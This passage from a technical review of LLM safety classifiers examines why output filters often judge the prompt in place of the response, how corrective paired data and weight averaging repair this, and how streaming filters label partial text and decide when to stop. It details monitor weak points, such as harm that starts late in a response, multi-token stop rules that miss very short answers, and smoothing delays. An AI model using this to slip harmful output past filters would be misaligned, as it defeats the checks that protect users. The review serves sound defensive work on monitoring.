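When the original guard's accuracy fell, its confidence scores also became unreliable. Pham and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. The gap was between 2 and 9 percentage points on prompts and responses, but between 39 and 49 points on ATBench and two benchmarks of written policies. A threshold that works well on familiar kinds of text may therefore be useless on unfamiliar ones.

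### Why some classifiers move and others don't

Anthropic's input classifier could judge whole exchanges, but Mishra and colleagues had to retrain ProtectAI's detector before it could. The two experiments differ in many ways, so any explanation for the different results is partly inference.

The training label is the most likely cause. ProtectAI's detector had learned to recognize prompts written to hijack a model, and a harmful answer need not resemble one. Anthropic's classifier had learned to recognize dangerous weapons information. A question about making a nerve agent and its answer share a subject, so what the classifier learned from questions could plausibly apply to answers. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation, since ProtectAI's detector did well once it had learned the new label.

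There is more direct evidence that training text also matters. Pham and colleagues improved one guard's F1 on agent logs by 37 points just by training it on examples that included such logs. Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers off the shelf, and the two that gained most from the response were also the two trained on responses.

Architecture looks less important. ProtectAI's detector and WildGuard have very different designs but performed equally well after fine-tuning. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), when guards process text strictly from left to right, as most language models do, their decisions depend on where the evidence appears in the text. This could affect a guard trained on prompts when a long response follows the prompt. It can't explain why ProtectAI's detector failed, because that detector processes the whole text at once. The size of the underlying model may also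 matter. Claude Haiku 3.5 is a general chat model and had probably learned a lot about conversations before Anthropic made it a classifier, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

Giving a classifier the prompt along with the response isn't enough to make it work. Anthropic's classifier and ProtectAI's detector both received the two together, and only one of them worked.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the contrast. When the main model refuses a harmful request, Mishra and colleagues' test counts it as an error if the classifier flags the exchange, and such exchanges are very common in their data. In Anthropic's test, flagging one barely hurts the classifier's score, because the testers were looking for forbidden answers, so a block counted as a success, and because ordinary traffic contains few requests for weapons. A classifier that still judged mainly the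 prompt could therefore do badly in Mishra and colleagues' test and well in Anthropic's.

A reused input filter may be enough for a company that only wants to stop dangerous exchanges, but a company that wants to allow safe answers to risky questions needs a classifier that has learned to tell those answers from harmful ones.

### Guards trained for both positions

Many developers avoid the problem by training one guard for both jobs, but these guards still tend to score lower on responses than on prompts. Lenin and colleagues collected published F1 scores for several of them. The averages in the table cover seven prompt benchmarks and six response benchmarks. Only HarmBench, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest are in both groups, and the table lists their prompt scores before their response scores.

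| Guard | Prompts, average | Responses, average | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.4 | 70.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 97.2 / 83.3 | 70.6 / 63.7 | 73.0 / 66.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.6 | 57.3 / 62.9 | 71.6 / 74.9 | 54.3 / 52.4 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 81.4 | 98.9 / 86.3 | 80.7 / 83.2 | 88.9 / 75.4 |
| NemoGuard | 82.9 | 78.1 | 75.2 / 81.4 | 86.8 / 87.6 | 81.6 / 77.5 |
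| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.0 | 72.9 | 98.7 / 71.1 | 86.3 / 81.9 | 88.1 / 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 86.2 | 83.6 | 100.0 / 87.2 | 86.1 / 86.1 | 88.9 / 78.9 |

Every guard has a lower average F1 on responses than on prompts, with gaps ranging from 2.6 points for Qwen3Guard to 14.1 for PolyGuard. But the averages come from different benchmarks, and F1 depends heavily on how much of a test set is harmful. All of HarmBench's prompts are harmful by design, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of 100 on them. The same filter would get 67 on HarmBench's responses, half of which are harmful, and 29 on WildGuardTest's responses, of which 16.7% are harmful.

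Results differ across the benchmarks that label both prompts and responses. On WildGuardTest, all six guards with scores do worse on responses, by 2 to 14 points. On Aegis 2.0, three do better on responses, two do worse and one scores the same on both. Lenin and colleagues conclude that judging responses is harder on all three benchmarks, but they base this on their own two guards, each of which judges only prompts or only responses. Other developers' guards, which judge both, show a less consistent pattern.

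Some of the difference may come from the labels. WildGuardTest's annotators agreed less about response harm than about prompt harm, and inconsistent labels limit how well any classifier can score.

PolyGuard's weakness on responses seems to be real. It also appeared in the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, and it persists on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages that labels both the prompt and the response in each conversation. PolyGuard scored 87.1 on prompts and 74.1 on responses there. Llama Guard 3's gap was only 2.3 points on this benchmark, compared with 8.9 in the English averages. A shortage of responses in training is unlikely to be PolyGuard's problem, since more than half of its training examples include a response.

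A guard model can also need different settings for prompts and responses. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the strict and loose modes of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 on OpenAI's prompts by 6.3 points and lowered it on the prompts of the first Aegis set by 10.2. On the six response benchmarks, the same switch never changed F1 by more than 1.5 points. On Aegis 2.0, which includes both prompts and responses, it lowered F1 by 5.3 points on prompts and 0.2 on responses. Someone who tested the two modes only on responses would see almost no reason to prefer either one.

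### Does learning one job help with the other?

The transfer tests take a classifier already trained for one position and use it in the other. Joint training instead trains one model on both prompts and responses from the start, and each kind of example could help or hinder learning from the other. Rao and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing WildGuard with separate models, each trained on the same data for only one of WildGuard's three tasks.

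| Test | Joint training | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompts, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Responses, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Responses, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusals, XSTest responses | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Joint training made almost no difference for prompts. For responses, it raised F1 by 6 points on the public benchmarks but by less than 1 on WildGuardTest, whose examples come from the same process as the training data. It therefore helped mainly on responses that differed from those in training.

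Another experiment by Rao and colleagues suggests where that benefit came from. They removed one source at a time from the joint training data. One source was 9,491 prompts from older safety data sets, written by human annotators and with no responses attached. Removing it lowered F1 for responses on the public benchmarks from 82.4 to 76.4, exactly the score of the model trained only on responses. The match may be partly a coincidence, and they do not discuss it. But the drop is direct evidence that a guard trained on some responses can get better at judging responses by also training on prompts without responses. The benefit depended on the source, because removing 1,888 prompts from real chatbot users lowered the same score by only half a point.

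Later guards still use the joint approach. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers finance, medicine and law, predicts the prompt label when the input is only a prompt, and both labels when it is a prompt-response pair. Its training therefore includes inputs with no response, which Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuning did not. That may be a simple way to prevent the kind of collapse they saw in Llama Guard 3, although nobody has tested it on their data.

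StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' guard, also classifies both prompts and responses. Its largest version has an average F1 of 88.2 on prompts and 81.9 on responses that it reads one token at a time. The researchers tried several ways of calculating the training targets for unfinished responses, and the average F1 ranged from 79.0 to 81.9 on responses but only from 87.7 to 88.2 on prompts. Developers may therefore be able to improve a guard on one task without harming the other, but a better score on responses doesn't necessarily bring a better score on prompts.

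The multilingual output filter by Lenin and colleagues allows a rough comparison in the opposite direction. Before they added corrective examples, it was trained only on the response-labeled part of PolyGuard's training data. It has 0.8 billion parameters and scored 64.9 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts. The smallest PolyGuard, which has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained to classify both prompts and responses, scored 66.8. Training only on responses gave no visible advantage, although the two models have different designs and the output filter had to decide before seeing the whole response. Adding the corrective examples raised the filter's score to 83.1, a far larger change than the 1.9-point gap between the two models.

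## Why do some output filters judge the prompt instead of the response?

The corrective examples come from a repair that Lenin and colleagues designed for the English version of HaloGuard 2.0. That filter received both the prompt and the response, but at first it mostly judged the prompt. It flagged refusals and educational answers because the user's question sounded dangerous. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that works well enough on the training data but isn't what the developer wanted the model to learn.

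### How training data rewards the shortcut

HaloGuard 2.0 scores a response after every token, so its training data needs a label for every token. Every token in a safe response is labeled safe. In an unsafe response, tokens are labeled safe up to the onset, the point where the harmful content begins, and unsafe from there on.

The first training set had 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Of the unsafe responses, 141,599 (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues had used models with reduced safety training to write harmful answers, and such models tend to start answering immediately.

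Suppose one of these answers starts with the word "To". The guard has to learn to score this word as unsafe, although plenty of harmless answers start with it too. Only the prompt distinguishes the two cases, so training pushes the guard to label the response before there is much of it to read. The guard then rarely needs to change its label, because the correct label changes partway through in only 3,122 responses, or 0.7% of the set. Lenin and colleagues gave tokens near such a change five times the usual weight in training, and the guard's input starts with a short policy that lists refusals, caveats and academic explanations as safe, but neither measure prevented the shortcut.

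The shortcut can score fairly well on this training set without reading any responses. About 264,000 of the responses answer harmful prompts. If these include all the unsafe responses, a filter that flagged all 264,000 would have roughly 100% recall, 55% precision and an F1 of 71 out of 100. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe, the same strategy would have an F1 of only 12 or 13. Reading the response could therefore improve a guard's score much more on that corpus.

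Other data sets have the same weakness. According to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, most unsafe responses in existing safety data sets turn harmful near the beginning. A classifier can therefore look effective by reacting to an unsafe prompt or to alarming words early in the response.

### The test with matched pairs

Lenin and colleagues generated 332 matched pairs to test whether their guard's verdicts depended on the responses. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful response and passes the safe one. The researchers fixed this test set before they generated the corrective data, and it shares no prompts with the training data. The table shows the guard's results before the repair, with counts calculated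 from the published percentages.

| Responses flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% |

Lenin and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the last row. A guard that read the responses and often misjudged them would sometimes get a pair backwards, flagging the safe response but not the unsafe one. This guard flagged 198 of the unsafe responses and 152 of the safe ones. If it had judged the two responses in each pair independently, it would have gotten about 61 pairs backwards, but it got none backwards. The prompt, which both responses share, must therefore have determined most of the verdicts.

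This guard made many mistakes, and each time it gave both responses in the pair the same verdict. The fact that it never got a pair backwards is informative only because it made so many mistakes, since a perfect guard would never get one backwards either. The response did have some influence, because a guard that used only the prompt could not have judged any pair correctly.

The two responses in a pair may also use similar words, so the pairs alone can't rule out that the guard was reacting to the responses' vocabulary. As further evidence, the guard's median first alarm on the unsafe responses came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

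But an early alarm can have other causes. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to predict whether a response is likely to become harmful, so it may raise an early alarm by design. For *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first openly harmful token in 300 responses. Two streaming guards, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to raise the alarm before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to individual alarming words rather than to the prompt.

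The scores at the start of a response are harder to explain without the prompt. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of the false positives came within the first three tokens. After one token, the average score was already 0.59 for safe responses that the guard went on to flag, compared with 0.24 for those it passed. The guard can tell very little about an answer from one token, so nearly all of this difference must come from the prompt.

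### Why more safe examples did not fix it

Lenin and colleagues tried to reduce a guard's false positives by training it on more safe examples. They relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe but didn't add unsafe responses to match. The false positive rate fell by half, but recall fell by 17 points. They think the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe, which means it was still classifying responses by topic.

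Each safe response was then paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length. The two differ only in whether they give real help with something harmful. A filter that judges only the prompt gives both responses the same label and gets one wrong, so it can improve only by reading the response.

The same company had already paired every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart for its input filter (*HaloGuard 1.0*, Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026). An output filter needs pairs in which the prompt stays the same and the response changes. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies this idea to small language models that grade answers. In one example, a question about pickpocketing has one answer that gives the illegal instructions and another that refuses, and the correct grade is different for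 each.

Twins can also introduce a new shortcut. In an early version of the corrective data, the safe and unsafe twins came from different language models. After training on them, the guard handled 88% of the matched test pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think this gap arose partly because the guard had learned to recognize each model's writing style. The test pairs were produced the same way as the training twins, so style may have helped there too, while the benchmarks contain responses from many other sources. In later versions, the same model wrote both twins.

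### Building the corrective data

To decide what the new examples should cover, Lenin and colleagues collected the guard's errors on their own development data and on the six benchmarks. They checked 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version of the guard and found that about two-thirds were real mistakes by the guard. The benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4% of the cases, and the benchmark and the guard were based on different policies in 18.1%. Some cases were counted in more than one category.

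The researchers grouped the real errors by type. The prompt caused some false alarms, and innocent phrases such as "kill the lights" caused others. The guard also had trouble with very short answers, with subtle harm in everyday areas such as privacy and property crime, and with responses that refuse at first and then comply. The researchers used these types as starting points for 106,043 new responses, about half of them unsafe. An independent judge checked the labels of every pair.

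About half of the unsafe responses (51.2%) open with safe text, such as a caveat or a general overview. Lenin and colleagues generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. For the first training set, they estimated this point by asking an AI judge to quote the first harmful passage. The new data contains 27,280 responses whose correct verdict changes partway through, nearly nine times as many as the first set, even though the first set is much larger overall.

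### Averaging two models

Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the original guard on the corrective data alone. They then averaged the two models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each weight in the released model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the original and corrected guards:

released = ½ × original + ½ × corrected.

They used averaging because the corrected guard judged responses better but did worse overall. In an early round, its average F1 on the benchmarks was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the original guard. Training a new guard on both data sets together gave 70.7. The corrected guard's scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before. Averaging restored the spread of the scores while keeping most of the correction.

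Averaging also brought back some of the original fault. In another early comparison, the averaged model had a higher F1 than the corrected model (81.0 versus 76.3), but its recall for harm that starts partway through a response was only 47.6%, compared with 72.6% for the corrected model. Lenin and colleagues suggest that services may prefer a model closer to the corrected one if catching harm early matters more to them than overall F1.

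### How much the repair improved the filter

The released model's average F1 on the six benchmarks was 83.6, up from 72.8. False positives fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The table gives the error rates in percent before and after the repair.

| Benchmark | False positive rate, before | After | Miss rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5 | 17.7 | 31.2 | 21.1 |
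| BeaverTails | 26.0 | 18.3 | 32.5 | 19.4 |
| XSTest responses | 14.1 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 7.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1 | 4.9 | 28.7 | 30.1 |

F1 rose most on the XSTest responses (17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (13.0 points). Both consist mainly of safe responses, many of them to prompts that sound harmful, so a guard that judges the prompt would produce many false positives. The false positive rate fell by more than 60% on both, as expected if the guard now relied less on the prompt. On Aegis 2.0, however, the rate barely changed.

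The largest remaining problem also appears on WildGuardTest. The released model misses 30.1% of the harmful responses there, slightly more than before the repair, although it makes fewer false alarms.

The improvement in F1 doesn't measure how much of the shortcut is gone. The corrective data also targeted innocent phrases, short answers and subtle harm, and better handling of any of these could have raised F1. The twins from different models had already shown that accuracy on the matched pairs can rise sharply while F1 hardly moves. Lenin and colleagues don't report how the released model does on the pairs. Even high accuracy on them would be hard to interpret, because the pairs came from the same process as the corrective data and favor a model trained on it.

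The benchmark results also come from the developer's own tests. Lenin and colleagues chose the filter's two decision thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to measure its performance. To check how much this helped, they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other. The average F1 was 83.3, so choosing the thresholds on the test benchmarks made little difference.

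This check doesn't cover the corrective data. The researchers excluded exact copies and near-duplicates of the test items from that data, but they designed it to target the kinds of errors the guard made on those benchmarks. The gain could be smaller on a benchmark they didn't use for the repair.

The multilingual version had the same advantage, because its corrective examples came from its failures on PolyGuardPrompts, the benchmark on which it scored 83.1. Its misses fell by 76%, from 1,531 to 360, but its false positives fell by only 26%, from 1,999 to 1,482. In the English version, false positives fell slightly more than misses. The corrective data therefore seems to fix whatever errors its examples target, not just the prompt shortcut.

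### Other approaches, and how common the shortcut is

Changing the labels may also help. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for models that process both images and text. In its training data, positions in the prompt and early in the response are labelled as ordinary, and only the position just before the first clearly harmful token is labelled as a warning sign. The detector is therefore never trained to flag a harmful prompt itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that harm may emerge gradually, which makes it hard to choose the right position.

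Ant Group trained its guard, SingProbe, on unsafe prompts paired with both harmful and safe responses, so that the guard couldn't infer the response label from the prompt. The training formula also gives more weight to the tokens that the guard scores as most dangerous. The harmless opening of an unsafe response therefore has little influence, and training doesn't push the guard to flag it. With the same data and underlying model, this formula reached an average F1 of 87.3 on eight response benchmarks, compared with 85.4 when every token had equal weight. *SingProbe Technical Report* doesn't establish how much of this gain comes from relying less on the prompt.

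Lenin and colleagues report the matched-pair test only for their own guards, so it is unclear how common the shortcut is. WildGuard doesn't seem to depend on it heavily, since it flagged far fewer exchanges in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues when it was given the response as well as the prompt. Its training data includes matched refusals and compliant answers, which are a simpler version of the twins. Contrasts of this kind can leave a guard with a different fault. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues found that guards can treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. They link this error to training data in which refusals were almost always labeled safe.

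## What changes when the filter must judge an unfinished response?

A streaming filter starts to judge a response after only a few words, when the prompt still makes up most of the evidence. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins to say what someone would first need in order to synthesize a compound. The next words could turn it into a refusal, a textbook overview or a full procedure.

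A filter trained on complete responses never had to judge one without knowing how it would end. When it judges an unfinished response, it can make two new mistakes: stopping a response that would have stayed safe, or stopping a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal the late stops, because a response usually counts as caught if the filter triggers at any point. Fang and colleagues also score streaming guards this way.

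### Running a full-response filter on partial text

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained language models to classify complete responses, then ran the same classifiers again after every token. They counted a response as harmful once a set number of tokens had triggered an alarm. They also trained a streaming monitor, SCM, on three of the same models. The table gives the macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

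| Underlying model | Classifier on complete responses | Same classifier, token by token | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.4 | 93.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

False alarms caused the largest drop. When the 7B classifier ran token by token, its recall rose from 92.3% to 98.4%, but its false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%. A filter that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would have almost the same rates on this data set, 98.8% and 37.5%. The match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the classifier judges the prompt when little of the response has been written.

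A streaming filter also has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each check of a safe response has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the filter checks after each of 16 sentences. If the errors were independent, it would stop 1 − 0.995¹⁶ = 7.7% of safe responses. With a check after each of 160 tokens, it would stop 55%. The real figures would be lower because errors on neighboring tokens are far from independent. But at a fixed threshold, extra checks can only add false alarms.

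Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in released guards in *SentGuard*. WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 on complete responses in their own test set, StreamSafe, but flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point when it checked them sentence by sentence. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3 and also flagged 45%, and Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 and flagged 59%. StreamSafe is an unusually hard test because its responses include the model's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request at length before the model declines it. On WildGuardTest, the same three guards flagged 8% to 15% of the safe responses.

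### Labels for text that has not turned harmful yet

Training a filter on partial responses is difficult because most data sets have only one label for each complete response, and that label may not be true of the beginning. Suppose two responses share the same harmless opening, and then one gives dangerous instructions and the other doesn't. If each opening inherits the label of its full response, the same text gets both labels, "unsafe" and "safe". Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training then pushes the opening's score toward 0.5, even though nothing in the opening is harmful.

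Their solution keeps the single label but, like the training formula for Ant Group's SingProbe, gives more weight to the tokens that score as most dangerous. They use activation probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's current score for that token (they set the formula's temperature, which controls how uneven the weights are, to 1). A token with a score of 2 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The weighting also heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a safe response during training.

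Other developers create new labels for the partial text, and they disagree about what those labels should mean.

#### Labeling individual words

Li and colleagues built their data set, FineHarm, by labeling the words in about 29,000 responses. They had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless, then applied a simple rule to the words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence count as harmful, while words such as prepositions, and all words in harmless sentences, do not. About a third of the words in harmful responses were labeled harmful. They had first tried two other methods, including having a strong language model pick out the harmful words, but neither gave reasonable labels.

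The rule is crude because it treats an ordinary noun such as "water" as harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss some nuances of harmful content.

During training, the monitor also judges the complete response, and an extra penalty keeps the two judgments consistent. With r for the predicted probability that the response is harmful and c for the highest score of any token, the penalty is

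−log(1 − r + r × c).

If r is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. Without the penalty, the macro F1 of the 1.5B monitor fell from 97.9 to 92.5, although the other two sizes lost less than 1.5 points.

The monitor stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of their text, and it stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30%. The test responses came from the same process as the training data, so the monitor could be less accurate and slower on responses from other sources.

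#### Finding the first unsafe token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard learns from a single boundary in each response. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers cut an unsafe response after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the boundary. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot.

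This test alone can place the boundary too early, because some models write harmful continuations no matter what the last token was. A second language model therefore judged the text up to that point, with instructions not to guess what would come next. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary, which has the same role in training as HaloGuard 2.0's onset.

On seven English response benchmarks, the largest streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete responses. The average loss across all the tests in the report was about two points. Some of this loss may come from a difference in design, since the streaming version uses a small classification layer while the other generates its verdict as text.

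#### Forecasting the rest of the response

Kavumba and colleagues also sampled continuations to train StreamGuard, but they used them to predict harm instead of locating it. For the text up to token t, the training target is

v_t = (1/M) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M),

where M is the number of continuations and each s is a guard's harm score, between 0 and 1, for the response with that continuation. They used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If 12 of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if nothing harmful had appeared so far. Qwen3Guard's second test would reject the same text as a boundary.

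Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. A stop counts as on time if it comes before the end of that sentence. The last column gives the false positive rate on safe responses from XSTest. In the last two rows, the target was the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the mean. All figures are percentages.

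| Guard (8B versions) | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, mean score | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream with about the same rate of false positives. The advantage is less clear for the mid-sized versions, where StreamGuard missed fewer (4.8% compared with 6.3%) but had more false positives (6.0% compared with 4.9%).

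The timing test is also easier than it looks. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so a guard that reacted to the prompt alone could still stop most of them on time. The test provides little evidence about how well a guard handles responses that turn harmful later.

A forecast also depends on which model is assumed to continue the text. When all the continuations came from Llama 3 8B, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the responses on time, but with Qwen2.5 7B it stopped only 85.9%. A company whose model usually stops short of giving dangerous answers might therefore get too many alarms from a guard trained on continuations from models that do so less often.

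#### Labeling the text after each sentence

Yu and colleagues think single tokens carry too little meaning, so their guard, SentGuard, judges the response after each sentence. They built a data set of 62,000 full and partial conversations, in which each partial response has its own label of safe, uncertain or unsafe. For harmful responses, they took more samples around the sentence where the harm first appears. They trained the guard first on complete responses, then on complete and partial ones together.

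Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences, and it flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. The two-sentence window starts at the beginning of the response, not where the harm begins, so a guard that reacts to the prompt could do well on the first figure. Only its false alarms on safe responses would reveal that it was reacting to the prompt. SentGuard's false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on SafeRLHF.

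Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete responses only. On WildGuardTest, it caught 61.3% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the full method. It raised its first alarm at sentence 8.9 on average, compared with 2.6. Training on complete responses can therefore make a guard raise alarms too late as well as too early.

They argue that this improvement isn't just due to a lower threshold, because it persists later in the response. But a lower threshold would also catch more harm at every stage, and their comparison doesn't include the false alarms of the version trained on complete responses. The full method's low false positive rate on WildGuardTest is better evidence that it isn't simply flagging more text, whether harmful or not.

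The underlying model's size made almost no difference. Versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters all caught 89.6% to 89.8% of the harmful StreamSafe responses within two sentences, so the labels seem to matter more than the model.

### How much the first third of a response reveals

Mishra and colleagues tested whether guards need this special training. They had fine-tuned five classifiers on complete responses, and they tested these on the prompt plus the first 10% of each response, then the first 20%, and so on. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they reached with the full response. Llama Guard 3, whose AUPRC had fallen sharply without the response, recovered to about 0.78 at 30%. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement came within the first 10%.

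The two experiments measured different things, so although this result looks much better than the one Li and colleagues got from full-response classifiers, the two can't be compared directly. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful responses above safe ones when all of them are at the same stage. A working filter has to apply a stop rule at every stage, and one false alarm ends the response. For example, with the threshold that worked best for complete responses, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost every exchange before the response had started, so a filter that ran its first check at that point would block nearly everything.

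The prompt also accounts for a large part of the 85–95%, since the other four classifiers reached 55–72% of their full AUPRC from the prompt alone. A live filter can't wait until exactly 30% of a response has been written, because the response's length isn't known until it ends.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a complete stop-or-continue system, so they can't say how many safe responses it would block, how many harmful ones it would pass or how much harmful text it would let through before stopping. But their experiment shows that the early part of a response contains useful evidence, even for guards that never trained on partial text. The fixed threshold may also understate how well a classifier trained for early decisions could perform.

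### Deciding when to stop

A guard that scores every token needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. A single threshold would stop a response because of one odd token, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores would miss a short harmful answer. The English version of HaloGuard 2.0 combines two conditions. With p_t for the probability that the response is unsafe up to token t, it stops at the first token where

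p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

Suppose the first five scores are 0.20, 0.72, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.74.

| Token | Score | At least 0.975? | This score and the previous one at least 0.70? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | No | No | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | No | No, the previous score was 0.20 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.65 | No | No | Continue |
| 4 | 0.71 | No | No, the previous score was 0.65 | Continue |
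| 5 | 0.74 | No | Yes | Stop |

The decision is final, so a low score at the sixth token would not restart the response. If the third score had been 0.70 instead of 0.65, the filter would have stopped two tokens earlier.

Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. Rules that require long runs of high scores can do well on benchmarks because most harmful responses there are long, so the short ones they miss barely lower the average F1. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has this weakness. It flags a response only after three scores in a row of at least 0.675, so it can never flag a response of one or two tokens, and it would not flag the five tokens in the table.

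The monitor by Li and colleagues counts harmful tokens wherever they appear and stops when the count reaches k. As they raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for products for children and a larger one for customer service. Because the count never goes down, a long safe response has more chances to reach k than a short one.

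Anthropic's probes, which are now part of its production system, average the scores instead. With z_t for the raw score at token t, the smoothed score is

z̄_t = (1/M) × (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)).

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes with M = 16, so each smoothed score is the mean of the last 16 raw scores. When running the probes, they instead use an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number, updated after each token, rather than the last 16 scores.

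An invented example shows how smoothing differs from HaloGuard's rule. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher scores mean more danger. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, a probability above 0.999. HaloGuard's rule would stop the response at that token. The mean of the 16 scores is −1.4, a probability of 0.20, so a smoothed filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the response continue.

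But smoothing also delays the detection of real harm. If the scores change from −2 to 2 when the harm begins, the mean doesn't rise above 0 until the ninth harmful token. A score of 2 is a probability of 0.88, so HaloGuard's rule would stop the response at the second. A few extra tokens may matter little for weapons information, where a useful answer usually needs many sentences, but they matter more if the whole harmful answer is one short sentence.

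### Holding text back

By the time a filter stops a response, the model has usually written some harmful text already. The user doesn't have to see it if the application always keeps the newest tokens hidden for a moment. Suppose the filter needs d tokens after the onset to recognize the harm, the application holds back the newest B tokens, and the model writes v tokens per second. Then

harmful tokens shown = d − B (or 0 if B is larger than d),

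added delay = B / v seconds.

If the filter needs 25 tokens to detect harm and there is no buffer, the user sees 25 harmful tokens. When the model writes 50 tokens per second, a 10-token buffer cuts this to 15 and adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, and a 25-token buffer hides all of them and adds half a second. Waiting for a complete 500-token response would take 10 seconds.

Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe policies, where even a small leak is unacceptable. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back only the first tokens until the first check, and keeping an input filter for the most severe categories. Holding back the first tokens would protect the user from answers that are harmful right away, but not from those that turn harmful after the held text is released.

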